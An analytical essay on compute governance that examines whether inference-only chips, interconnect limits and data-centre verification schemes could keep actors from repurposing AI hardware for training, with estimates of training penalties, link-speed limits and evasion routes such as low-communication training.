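Almost all large language models are transformers. Their layers alternate between attention, in which each token draws on information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Sohu leaves out the circuits that other kinds of model need, which makes room for many more multipliers. According to Etched's announcement, a server with eight Sohus would generate over 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 23,000 for eight H100s. Both figures are totals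 across all users.

Sohu runs only transformers, so its buyers can't use it for other kinds of model, such as the convolutional networks common in image recognition. It would lose most of its value if developers abandoned transformers.

Sohu runs only transformers, but frontier developers train transformers too. It keeps its weights in ordinary high-bandwidth memory, so the owner can overwrite them, and most of the backward pass through a transformer consists of the matrix multiplications that Sohu does fastest. The remaining steps, such as the derivative of the function that turns attention scores into proportions, might run on an ordinary processor. If Sohu's circuits only pass data forward through the layers and don't let another processor read the intermediate results, it may be very hard to train on. If they don't have these limits, restricting the chip to transformers hardly protects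 against training at all, and its extra multipliers could make it better at training than a GPU. A safety specification should therefore not treat a chip as safer just because it is narrow.

### Chips for one model

The Canadian start-up Taalas goes furthest by building a model's weights into the circuits. On its HC1, the wiring beside each multiplier determines the weight, so the chip doesn't have to fetch weights from memory. This removes the memory bottleneck that limits decode. It also makes much of the usual hardware unnecessary. The HC1 does without high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips, liquid cooling and fast external links, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

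The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. Taalas measured over 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An H100 running the same model for one user at 8 bits per weight could not exceed about 420. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) describes the HC1 as about ten times as fast as Cerebras's chip, at a twentieth of the cost to build and a tenth of the power. Some of the HC1's advantage comes from storing weights at only 3 and 6 bits, which makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

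Training changes every weight at every step, but the HC1's 8 billion weights are built into the chip, so its owner can't change them, whatever software they run. Premise 1 therefore holds for one small model, since the HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B extremely well and can't train it.

It is much less clear that this would work for the models people most want to use. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The HC1 needs 815 square millimetres of silicon to run it, close to the largest chip that current lithography machines can print in one piece. At the same density, Amazon's new Ergo model, with 1.1 trillion weights, would need nearly 140 such chips, plus the fast links between them that the HC1 leaves out.

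Hardwired chips also go out of date quickly. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months, because only the last layers of wiring change. But AI companies often replace their best models within months, and each replacement would require new chips. This is tolerable for a voice assistant or translation service that already works well enough, but probably not for a company that competes on having the best model. Taalas calls the HC1 a "technology demonstrator". The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* describes plans for a mid-sized reasoning model on the same platform, followed by a denser second-generation chip, the HC2.

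### Processors in phones and cars

A modern phone has a neural processing unit, or NPU, on its main chip. It runs small models for tasks such as recognising speech or sharpening photographs without draining the battery. NPUs save energy by using low-precision numbers and supporting a limited set of operations. Xu and colleagues point out that heat and shared memory limit how fast NPUs can run for long periods.

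Memory is the most obvious obstacle to training. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight takes up 4 GB and fits on many phones. Training it conventionally would take 128 GB. A phone with 8 GB could train at most a 500-million-parameter model, even if it used all its memory and stored no activations. Phones can still train very small models. Google has used people's phones to train the model that suggests the next word on its keyboard, by combining small updates from many devices.

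Car processors have to interpret camera images within milliseconds on limited power. Tesla's 2019 driving computer has two chips, each with two accelerators that multiply 8-bit whole numbers in a 96-by-96 grid. These numbers are precise enough for recognising a pedestrian but very awkward for training, because gradients range from large to minute and 8 bits allow only 256 evenly spaced values. The 8-bit formats that developers now use for training have unevenly spaced values, which cover a much wider range. Cars also have no fast links to one another, which makes it hard to train a model across many of them.

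Tesla originally developed a separate chip, Dojo, for training. In 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company's next car chips would be excellent for inference and at least fairly good for training. A company that uses one design for both purposes doesn't have to pay for two. This incentive may also explain why Amazon stopped developing Inferentia separately, and it works against the proposal to use inference-only chips for safety.

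### Machines for molecular simulation

The most specialised machines include the Anton supercomputers, which simulate how proteins and other molecules move rather than running language models. D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, builds them. A simulation calculates the forces between atoms, moves each atom very slightly, and repeats these steps billions of times. Anton's chips have circuits that calculate the force between a pair of atoms directly, and a network arranged like the block of space that the molecules occupy. The first Anton, completed in 2008, simulated a millisecond of a protein's motion, about a hundred times longer than any earlier simulation.

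Those circuits can't multiply large matrices, so they are useless for training or running a language model. Anton's chips also contain small programmable cores, which could do some matrix arithmetic, but far too slowly to be practical.

Anton is a narrow accelerator but not an inference chip, though it could still contribute to the strategy. Laboratories with machines like Anton could continue some of their work without GPUs, so a halt like Knaan Harpaz's would disrupt their research less. However, they would need a different machine for each kind of problem, and few problems have enough paying users to justify designing a chip.

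### Splitting inference between chips

Operators who already run prefill and decode on separate machines can use a different kind of chip for each. The first chip processes the prompt, builds the key-value cache, and sends it over the network to the second chip, which generates the answer. For an 8,000-token prompt to LLaMA 3-70B, the cache is about 1.3 GB, which takes 26 milliseconds to send over a 50 GB/s link. This transfer happens once per prompt, whereas training sends about 280 GB for each copy of the model at every step.

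Amazon announced a system of this kind, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026, and it is in limited preview. Trainium3 handles prefill, and a new chip with fast on-chip memory handles decode. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the model Ergo generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. Ergo uses 55 billion of its weights for each token. At 8 bits per weight, generating 2,200 tokens a second one at a time would require reading 121 TB per second, as much as 36 H100s can read together. Many systems reduce the amount of reading by guessing several tokens and checking them at once, but the calculation shows why Amazon turned to on-chip memory.

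Earlier in 2026, Amazon and Cerebras announced a similar arrangement, with Trainium for prefill and Cerebras's wafers for decode. NVIDIA, which licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, divides the work differently. Its GPUs do prefill and the attention part of decode, which reads each user's cache. Chips based on Groq's design do the feed-forward part, which reads only weights. The two kinds of chip exchange small messages for every layer of every token, so they need very fast links, but the Groq-based chips don't have to store the caches, which would soon fill their small memories.

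The decode chips in these systems might suit an inference-only strategy, but each system also includes flexible accelerators. A customer who buys Trainium3SR also gets Trainium3 chips, which can be used for training. Prefill may account for most of the arithmetic. If a user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000, eight-ninths of the weight multiplications happen during prefill. Operators can reduce prefill work by saving the caches of prompts that users send repeatedly, but they can't eliminate it.

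A separate prefill chip could make things worse. In 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a prefill GPU that can do a great deal of arithmetic but has cheaper, slower memory. Training is limited mostly by arithmetic, so a chip like this gives up relatively little of what training needs.

Amazon plans to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, with ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 but only five times the memory bandwidth, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). That would make it relatively better suited to prefill and training, and leave more of a role for a separate decode chip. If the industry moves in this direction, governments could leave decode chips unregulated and concentrate on prefill chips. They would then have to regulate a large part of the inference market, because a model must process every prompt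 in prefill before it can answer.

### Where the boundaries fall

The HC1 is harder to classify than it first seems, because its owner can adjust the model with low-rank adapters, or LoRA. These are small add-on matrices that the chip keeps in ordinary memory. For each built-in matrix W, the owner supplies two thin matrices, A and B, and the chip computes

output = Wx + B(Ax)

where x is the input. With a typical thickness, or rank, of 16, adapters for all the large matrices in Llama 3.1 8B contain about 42 million numbers, half a per cent of the number in the model itself. This is enough to change the model's tone or teach it a specialised task, but not to turn it into a frontier model.

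Creating the adapters is a small training job, but the HC1 is poorly suited even to that. Training them requires sending gradients backwards through the built-in matrices, which circuits laid out for inference may be unable to do. The HC1 therefore counts as inference-only. Its owner can still train adapters on a GPU, using the public copy of Llama, and load them onto the HC1 to alter the model's behaviour, including by weakening its safety training.

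Much larger adapters would change the answer. Full-rank adapters could cancel out a built-in matrix and replace it with any other, which would make the chip a programmable accelerator. A rule that exempted chips with fixed weights would therefore need to limit their memory for adjustable weights.

Cerebras's wafer is a flexible accelerator because it both trains and runs many kinds of model, though it looks more specialised than almost any other chip. In August 2024, Cerebras began selling fast inference on the same WSE-3 that it had launched for training a few months earlier. Willison reported 1,800 tokens a second with Llama 3.1 8B, which was remarkable at the time. Anyone classifying the wafer by its main use would have had to relabel the same hardware that summer.

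One phone is useless for large-scale training, but Plan A's planners calculated that enough phones and computers linked together could train a frontier model. Whether a chip is inference-only therefore depends partly on how many of those chips one actor can obtain and how well they can communicate with each other. A government could reasonably exempt a phone chip in a phone and still restrict a warehouse containing ten million of the same chips.

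By these standards, the TPU 8i, Maia 200 and Groq's first chip are inference-optimised, although the Groq chip's small memory puts it closer to the boundary. Trainium3 is a flexible accelerator. Among the data-centre chips here, only the HC1 is clearly inference-only. The market has produced very few inference-only chips on its own, which fits Scher and Thiergart's view that they are among the verification tools whose development must start early.

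| Chip | Status, December 2026 | What is fixed | Main obstacle to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and Blackwell Ultra | On sale | Very little | None |
| Google TPU 8t | Announced | Circuits favour neural networks | None |
| Google TPU 8i | Announced | Balance of memory and arithmetic; pod size | Smaller pods |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | In use at Microsoft | Preference for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers | Inference software; slower 16-bit arithmetic |
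| Amazon Trainium3 | On sale | Circuits favour neural networks | None |
| Amazon Trainium3SR decode chip | Limited preview | Reliance on on-chip memory | Probably memory capacity |
| Groq's first chip | In use | Timetable of operations, set by the compiler | 230 MB of memory; no ready-made training software |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | In use | Layout of one wafer-sized chip | None, with external memory |
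| Etched Sohu | Announced in 2024 | Transformer architecture | Possibly forward-only circuits |
| Taalas HC1 | Working demonstrator | The weights of Llama 3.1 8B | Weights that nobody can rewrite |
| Phone NPUs | On sale | Limited operations and coarse numbers | Memory, heat and slow links |
| Tesla's 2019 driving computer | In cars | 8-bit whole-number arithmetic | Coarse numbers; no fast links |
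| D. E. Shaw Research's Anton | In use | Calculation of forces between atoms | No circuits for large matrix multiplication |

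## How far inference chips can be repurposed for training

The simplest way to test whether a chip stays bad at training is to have skilled people try to train on it. They have trained models on Amazon's Inferentia and on the AI processors in phones and laptops. The largest had 4 billion weights, and people mostly adjusted existing models instead of creating new ones.

### Amazon's Inferentia

Scher and Thiergart think companies could repurpose some inference chips without much effort. Their evidence is Chaim Rand's blog post *Deep Learning Training on AWS Inferentia* (2023). Rand trained a small image-recognition model on Inferentia2 and on the first Trainium, which Amazon sold for training. Trainium was faster, but Inferentia2 was cheap enough to rent that each dollar bought about 39 per cent more training on the smallest machines, and even more on larger ones. Inferentia2 therefore had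 a training penalty of about 0.7 relative to Trainium, meaning training cost less on the chip sold for inference.

In a later post, *AI Model Optimization on AWS Inferentia and Trainium*, Rand raised the training speed of a single chip from 252 images a second to 1,093, mostly by using 16-bit numbers and copying ten batches to the chip at a time. The model has about 86 million weights and treats each image as 197 tokens, so at six operations per weight per token the chip did about 110 trillion useful operations a second. That is more than half of its advertised 16-bit peak of 190 trillion, which would be a good result on a GPU. The images were random noise, so Rand's test didn't show whether the model could learn.

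Inferentia2 is an easy case because it shares Trainium's cores. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports that it has half as many ports as Trainium for links to other chips. Both chips did poorly at training generative models because of slow networks and software bugs, according to the same report, but Amazon used them to train simpler models, such as ones that detect credit-card fraud. So premise 1 fails for Inferentia2 on small jobs, but nobody has shown what it would cost to train a large language model on thousands of these chips.

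### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple's Neural Engine, the AI processor in iPhones and Macs, is a harder test because Apple's public software allows only inference on it. The compiler also builds a model's weights into the program, so changing the weights normally requires recompiling the program. *ANE Training* describes how a developer known as maderix worked out the private commands that control the chip and used them to run a backward pass.

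*Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) extended this work and trained a 110-million-parameter language model on a Mac. At first, recompiling the program took 4.2 seconds per training step, over 80 per cent of the total time. Kumaresan then found that the Mac could unload the program, overwrite its weight files on disk and load it again in half a second. With this change, 1,000 steps took 22 minutes. The model learned very little. Its loss fell from 12.3 to around 9, while assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of 10.4. But the run had none of the numerical failures that had stopped an earlier project after one step.

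The current version of maderix's software avoids reloading altogether by passing the weights to the chip as if they were part of the input. It trains a 596-million-parameter model at 0.41 seconds per step. According to maderix, "the barrier has always been software support, not hardware capability."

The speeds suggest that hardware matters too. Kumaresan's system ran at about 3.5 per cent of the chip's measured peak, and maderix reports 5 to 9 per cent. If a large GPU run reaches 40 per cent, the Neural Engine does roughly a twelfth to a quarter as much training per unit of peak arithmetic. This is only a crude estimate of how much the hardware limits training, because the models were too small to keep the chip busy and the Mac's ordinary processor calculated the weight gradients and ran the optimiser.

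### Phones

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, fine-tuned models of up to 4 billion weights on two OnePlus phones. They trained only low-rank adapters, but this still required sending gradients back through the fixed weights, and the NPU's software had no operation for that. They wrote one that reads the weights already stored for inference and multiplies by them in the other direction. The phone's ordinary processor handled the adapters and the optimiser.

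The 4-billion-parameter model trained on 1.48 million tokens in about eight hours. Each step ran four times as fast with the NPU as in a well-optimised version without it. On a public test in which models assign tags to films, the phone-trained adapters for three models scored within about one percentage point of adapters trained on a GPU. These runs used external coolers. On a phone without one, training had to pause repeatedly and ran at about half the speed.

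An H100 running at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak could do the arithmetic for the eight-hour run in about 90 seconds, so about 300 phones would match one H100. Training LLaMA 3-70B from scratch in 44 days would take about 1.3 million phones at this speed, even if each had unlimited memory and perfect links to the others. Since they have neither, the real number would be far higher, if phones could do the training at all.

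Phones also have GPUs, which are easier to program. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone's GPU. Training on 405 of a user's past product reviews used about half a battery charge, and the adapters worked as well as ones trained on a server. An 8-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on anything longer than a few hundred tokens.

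Geyko and colleagues also found that software developers had paid little attention to training on phones. Apple's machine-learning framework, MLX, contained fast code for the backward pass, but it gave wrong answers and no program had ever called it. After they repaired it, training ran 1.47 times as fast and used a third less energy. Nine of the ten other software systems they examined had no fast code for this step. A chip can therefore look much worse at training than it is because nobody has written the software.

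### Why a missing backward pass is a weak barrier

If the forward pass turns inputs X into outputs Y by multiplying them by the weights W, the three multiplications that training needs for each matrix are

Y = XWᵀ
gradient for the inputs = GW
gradient for the weights = GᵀX

where G is the gradient arriving from the next layer and ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The first backward multiplication is just like a forward pass with the rows and columns of W swapped. If the owner of a chip can load any weights, they can load the swapped version. The second multiplies together two matrices that both depend on the data, and a transformer's attention step already does that whenever it compares tokens with one another. A chip that runs transformers with weights of the owner's choice therefore has most of the circuits that training needs.

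The owner may still be unable to use those circuits if the chip gives no access to its intermediate results, which may be true of Etched's Sohu. Other chips would then have to do the rest of the training work, and the benefit depends on how much is left. Each of the three multiplications is about a third of the arithmetic. If inference chips could do only the forward pass, moving it to them would let a fixed stock of GPUs train 1.5 times as much. If they could also calculate the gradients for the inputs, as the phone NPUs did, the GPUs could train three times as much. Both figures hold only if the intermediate results can travel between the machines quickly enough.

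A designer trying to prevent training would do better to block both matrix multiplications in the backward pass than to leave out the small operations between them, because an ordinary processor can do those small operations with little overhead.

Low precision is a weaker barrier to training than it used to be. In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, doing most of the multiplications in 4-bit numbers. Low precision can still cause problems on hardware built for inference. Zheng and colleagues compared one model's gradients with a 32-bit calculation and found an error of 9 per cent with 16-bit weights, 19 per cent with 8-bit weights and 98 per cent with 4-bit weights. Most of the 8-bit error came from the model's recurrent layers, which pass a running state, including its rounding errors, from token to token. Keeping only those layers at 16 bits cut the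 error to 10 per cent. Geyko and colleagues trained good adapters on a 4-bit model without recurrent layers, so the damage seems to depend on the model as well as the number of bits.

### Training with forward passes only

Some training methods don't use a backward pass at all. The best known for language models is MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues at Princeton published in 2023. It picks a random direction z in which to change all the weights w, runs the model twice with a small step ε each way, and compares the losses:

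g = [L(w + εz) − L(w − εz)] / 2ε

If g is positive, moving along z makes the model worse, so MeZO moves the weights the other way, by an amount proportional to g. It can recreate z from a random seed, so it doesn't have to store gradients or an optimiser's running averages. Training then takes about as much memory as inference. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on one 80 GB GPU, on which ordinary training with Adam could train only a 2.7-billion-parameter model. With a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning on 7 of 11 tasks.

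MeZO did far worse when Zheng and colleagues compared it with backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients with a backward pass:

| Model | Before training | MeZO | Backpropagation on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.8% | 37.9% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.9% | 37.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.2% | 34.8% | 61.1% |

MeZO took 5,000 steps to reach its score on the first model, while backpropagation took 478. On the Llama model, MeZO's results were indistinguishable from those of the untrained model.

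The difficulty is that two forward passes yield a single number, while a backward pass yields a gradient for every weight. If a model has d weights and the method averages over N random directions, the squared cosine of the angle between its estimate and the true gradient is about

N / (N + d)

A perfect estimate would score 1, but with 8 billion weights and 1,000 directions, the score is about one eight-millionth. Fine-tuning can still succeed because a trained model, unlike one with random weights, already has most of the necessary abilities, and changes in relatively few directions are enough to bring them out.

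Evolution strategies, a related family of methods, create many slightly altered copies of a model, score each copy on a task, and move the weights toward the alterations that scored best. In 2025 researchers at Cognizant used populations of only 30 copies to fine-tune models of up to 8 billion weights, and beat standard reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle. These methods suit reinforcement learning because it often gives the model just one score for a whole attempt, which reduces the advantage of backpropagation.

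A method called EGGROLL, also from 2025, restricts each alteration to a low-rank matrix, which lets a GPU evaluate many copies together. It trains billion-parameter models at up to 91 per cent of the speed of plain inference. It has also trained a language model from scratch using only whole-number arithmetic and no backward pass, which is evidence that whole-number circuits would not make training impossible. But the model was a small recurrent one, and training it took enormous populations of copies, which could offset much of the gain from evaluating each copy quickly.

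None of these experiments comes close to training a frontier model. The eight-hour phone run took about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and training LLaMA 3-70B, a 2024 model, takes about 180 million times as many. There is strong evidence that people can fine-tune models on inference hardware. The extra computation needed to train large models from scratch without a backward pass is unknown and probably enormous, but a better algorithm could reduce it, even on chips already sold.

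### How large a penalty would be enough

The threat from repurposing depends on the number of inference chips as well as on the penalty. If the world's inference fleet is R times as large as its training fleet, measured by what the same money would buy in training hardware, and the training penalty is P, then diverting every inference chip to training would add

R / P

times the original training capacity. Suppose the inference fleet is five times as large. A penalty of 10 would leave half the original training capacity available by diversion, and a penalty of 100 would leave 5 per cent. Nobody could divert the whole fleet without shutting down every AI service that depends on it. Diverting a fifth of it at a penalty of 10 would add 10 per cent.

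The penalty would need to rise as the inference fleet grew. If the fleet reached 20 times the size of the training fleet, keeping the potential diversion to 5 per cent would require a penalty of 400. The strategy is meant to encourage this growth, so a penalty that looks safe at the start may be too low after a decade of success.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and Thiergart use a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, offsetting a penalty of P takes log P / log a years. The table also includes a tenfold rate, because the threefold estimate covers models released up to 2023 and Scher and Thiergart expected progress to speed up if AI took over more of the research.

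| Training penalty | Capacity from diverting a fleet five times as large | Years to offset at 3× a year | Years to offset at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 5% | 4.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 6.3 | 3 |

After two years at the threefold rate, someone with inference chips and a penalty of 10 could therefore train about as good a model as someone with the same budget for training chips could at the start. Hardware also improves by about 1.3 times a year for the same price, which would shorten the two years to about 20 months for someone buying newer inference chips.

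Whether this defeats the strategy depends on its aim. If the aim is to prevent anyone else from ever training a model with a specific dangerous ability, a fixed penalty can only delay them. If the aim is to limit how many actors can compete at the frontier, the penalty stays useful for longer, because owners of training chips benefit from the same algorithms. Scher and Thiergart note that actors with the most computing power may still have the most capable models. The gap would close only if the new algorithms helped inference chips more than training chips, and researchers limited to inference chips would have every reason to look for such algorithms.

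The measured penalties, about 0.7 for Inferentia2 and very roughly 4 to 12 for the Neural Engine, are far below 100. On chips whose weights are part of the wiring, such as Taalas's HC1, the built-in weights cannot be trained at all. There are few measurements between these extremes, and a grant programme could usefully start by paying skilled teams to make more.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

NVIDIA has already tried to sell a chip that was good at one kind of work and bad at another. In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of NVIDIA's gaming cards that too few were left for gamers. That February, NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and halved its speed, and offered miners a separate range of cards. The company said a secure "handshake" between the chip, its firmware and its driver would prevent anyone from removing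 the limiter.

About three weeks after the launch, NVIDIA accidentally released a test driver that disabled the mining limiter. The company withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. In May it began selling cards with a revised limiter that the leaked driver couldn't disable. By August, mining software could run these cards at about 70 per cent of their normal mining speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. The slowdown from the limiter thus fell from a factor of 2 to about 1.4 within a few months and to 1 within a year. Ethereum mining, which the limiter targeted, didn't end until that September.

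The RTX 3060's mining limiter resembles Apple's software restrictions on the Neural Engine more than it resembles an inference-only chip. The card had the hardware to mine at full speed, and miners only had to stop it from slowing itself down. A leaked driver can't supply arithmetic or memory that training needs and a chip lacks, which is a good reason to put the penalty in the hardware. Miners could also avoid the limiter by mining currencies it didn't recognise. This workaround has a closer counterpart in training, where a forward-only method might avoid the operations a chip was missing.

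### Companies, small groups and states

A law-abiding company is the easiest actor to stop from training on inference chips. If it can buy GPUs legally, it will train on those even when the penalty is only slightly above 1, and regulators can see what it is doing. If regulators restrict GPUs but exempt inference chips, they can ban training as a condition of the exemption. An exemption for chips like Inferentia2 would need this condition from the start, because a penalty below 1 gives even an honest company a commercial reason to train on them. Software restrictions also discourage companies. Kumaresan's method, for example, depends on private Apple commands that could change without notice, so a company would be unwise to build a product on it.

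Small groups may ignore the rules, but they have limited money and expertise. Expertise is becoming less of an obstacle, because once one person has made a chip train, everyone else can copy the software. Kumaresan and maderix have both published theirs. Maderix wrote it over several weekends with help from Anthropic's Claude, and says AI tools can now adapt such code in hours. The lack of ready-made training software, one of the main obstacles on Groq's first chip, is therefore a poor long-term safeguard. Money is a more durable limit. A group with 1,000 inference chips and a penalty of 10 has the equivalent of 100 training chips, which is plenty for fine-tuning but far too few to train a frontier model.

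A state can afford both the engineers and the chips. Suppose it has 500,000 inference chips that a treaty exempts from inspection, each costing as much as an H100. At a penalty of 100, they would be equivalent to 5,000 H100s, which could train LLaMA 3-70B in about five weeks at 40 per cent of peak speed. A run 100 times as large would take ten years. A penalty of 100 might therefore prevent the state from secretly training a frontier model, but it would not stop the state from training one that was impressive in 2024. A penalty of about 1,000 would lengthen the LLaMA run to a year. Even then, if efficiency tripled each year, the state could match the result in four months by starting a year later.

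## Restricting how chips are connected instead of how they are designed

A state that owns 500,000 inference chips can use them for one large training run only if the chips can exchange data quickly enough. Governments could let data centres keep flexible chips but restrict the links between them. Copies of a model that serve users send out only tokens, so the links could be fast enough for tokens but far too slow for the gradients exchanged during training. A cluster of ordinary GPUs would then be poorly suited to training a large model.

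### Pods with narrow links

Scher and Thiergart give an example of such a limit. They would divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. The fast links are needed because even running a large model takes many chips working together. Everything that enters or leaves a pod would go through a switch with two settings, a normal one of 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second and a slow one of 1 megabit (125 kB) per second. Inspectors and cameras could check the setting without seeing the operator's code, data or weights.

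The slow setting is based on figures that Meta published for Llama 3.1 405B. During training, each copy of the model ran on 128 H100s and took 6.2 seconds per step. It sent and received 810 GB of gradients each step, or about 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, the same 128 chips could read about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kB per second, 1.5 million times less than training needed. Scher and Thiergart then assume that better training methods could cut the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 MB per second, and set the limit 100 times lower still, at about 130 kB per second. On these assumptions, a large training run would take about 100 times as long as on a normal network, while inference would stay within the limit.

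A developer could also split one model's layers among the pods instead of giving each pod a whole copy. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 pods could then process 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the messages between pods were 100 times smaller. Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens a second.

Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days, so operators would need the fast setting for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. Newer hardware may also need a faster link for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that 72 recent GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 handle up to about 1.4 MB of tokens per second, over ten times Scher and Thiergart's limit. The limit has to rise as inference gets faster, and a higher limit also restricts training less.

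Suppose the limit is 10 MB per second. An update to a model with one trillion weights, at one byte per weight, is 1 TB and takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. If the arithmetic for each step takes ten seconds, a training run that exchanges updates at every step will take about 10,000 times as long as it would with fast links.

A pod is still a small training cluster. A pod of 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak would need almost four years to train LLaMA 3-70B, but could easily fine-tune it. Chips ten times as fast would cut that to under five months, so regulators would have to shrink the pods, or at least stop them growing, as chips improved. That would conflict with the trend toward larger connected groups in inference hardware. A full group of 6,144 Maia 200 chips, for example, would have to be split into 48 pods.

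### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of the scheme from two machines, each with two A100 GPUs (the H100's predecessor), and measured the traffic between them during several kinds of work. Training language models produced 1 to 3 GB per second on average, and answering text queries produced about 10 kB per second. They also tested image and video generation, because files much larger than text might have exceeded their proposed limit of 1 MB per second. Image generation came closest, with peaks of about 700 kB per second. Video files are bigger, but each takes so long to generate that the machines sent less data per second. The only part of inference that exceeded the limit was loading the model at the start.

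They also tried a training method designed to communicate rarely. It reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the machines still exchanged data in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which set off the alarm. A hard limit would also have slowed the run. Sending 100 GB at 1 MB per second takes 28 hours, while the ordinary run, at about 2 GB per second, sent its 10 TB in under an hour and a half.

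The test confirms that the gap between training and inference exists on real machines, but it provides little evidence about security. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own computers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The test used four GPUs and models small enough to fit on one or two, and it did not include the experiments that take up much of an AI company's computing time.

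### Training that communicates rarely

The main technical objection to link limits is that chips may not need to exchange gradients at every training step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, the method that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before the groups average their changes. In the early results that Scher and Thiergart review, a model with 150 million weights did about as well with one exchange every 500 steps as with ordinary training. A model with 1.1 billion weights did slightly worse with one exchange every 125 steps, and worse still with one every 500. Separately, researchers compressed the messages 117-fold without harming fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart get their 10,000-fold reduction in data exchanged by multiplying a hundredfold reduction in the number of exchanges by a hundredfold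 reduction in their size, a calculation they admit is imprecise.

That assumption looked cautious in 2024 and now looks close to the state of the art. Covenant-72B, the largest run of this kind so far, trained a model with 72 billion weights using 20 copies that exchanged updates over the ordinary internet every 30 steps. Each update was compressed 146-fold relative to 32-bit numbers, so the copies sent about 2,200 times less data than if they had exchanged 16-bit gradients at every step. The run was small by frontier standards. Training on about 1.1 trillion tokens took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ operations, a thirteenth of LLaMA 3-70B's total and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The largest runs today are probably bigger still.

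If Covenant's savings carried over to a trillion-weight model with ten-second steps, a limit of 10 MB per second would slow training only about ninefold, while Scher and Thiergart's tighter limit would slow it about 700-fold. With the 10,000-fold saving they assume, the two limits would slow it twofold and 160-fold, respectively. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the exact limit, and 10 MB per second is probably too generous to rely on by itself.

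But the savings may not carry over. A data centre with 100,000 chips in pods of 128 would have to train nearly 800 copies, not 20. Copies that train separately diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. No published run shows how much would be wasted at that scale. Memory is also a constraint. Training conventionally takes 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 TB. A pod of 128 H100s holds about 10 TB, though pods of newer chips hold more.

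Scher and Thiergart doubt that better methods will ever completely close the gap in size between gradients and tokens, and regulators could tighten the limit as methods improve. Both arguments assume that training means updating all of a model's weights on large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, would work more easily over a low-bandwidth link.

### Plan A's data centres

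The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines narrow links with several other checks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the American and Chinese governments would trace existing chips through sales records, move them to licensed data centres and let each other's auditors in. The planners expect to find 98.5 per cent of all chips this way. The 1.5 per cent that stay hidden are a rough guide to how strict the limits need to be. If the licensed chips trained 66 times more slowly than normal, their combined training capacity would roughly equal that of the hidden chips, and tightening the limits further would bring less and less benefit.

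Inside the licensed data centres, operators would remove the fast network that joins racks of chips for training, and cap the ordinary one that carries prompts and answers. A device called a tap would copy all traffic on the ordinary network for inspectors to check. The operator would immediately give them a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it couldn't rewrite the record later. The inspectors would pick some answers at random, and a separate group of computers would run the declared model on the same prompts and compare the results. If one answer in a thousand were false, checking 5,000 of them would have a more than 99 per cent chance of exposing the operator.

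Sampling keeps the cost down. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's own. Tapping the much busier links inside the data centre is harder, and operators would probably have to phase those taps in. Secrecy is a bigger problem, because the computers that repeat the work need the model's weights and the users' prompts. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping these computers physically disconnected from every network.

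Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the secrecy problem, because they let an operator prove that it ran a certain program without revealing the data. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, call such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Sampling might help too. If a proof took a million times as much computation as the token it covered, proving one token in a billion would add only 0.1 per cent to the total computation.

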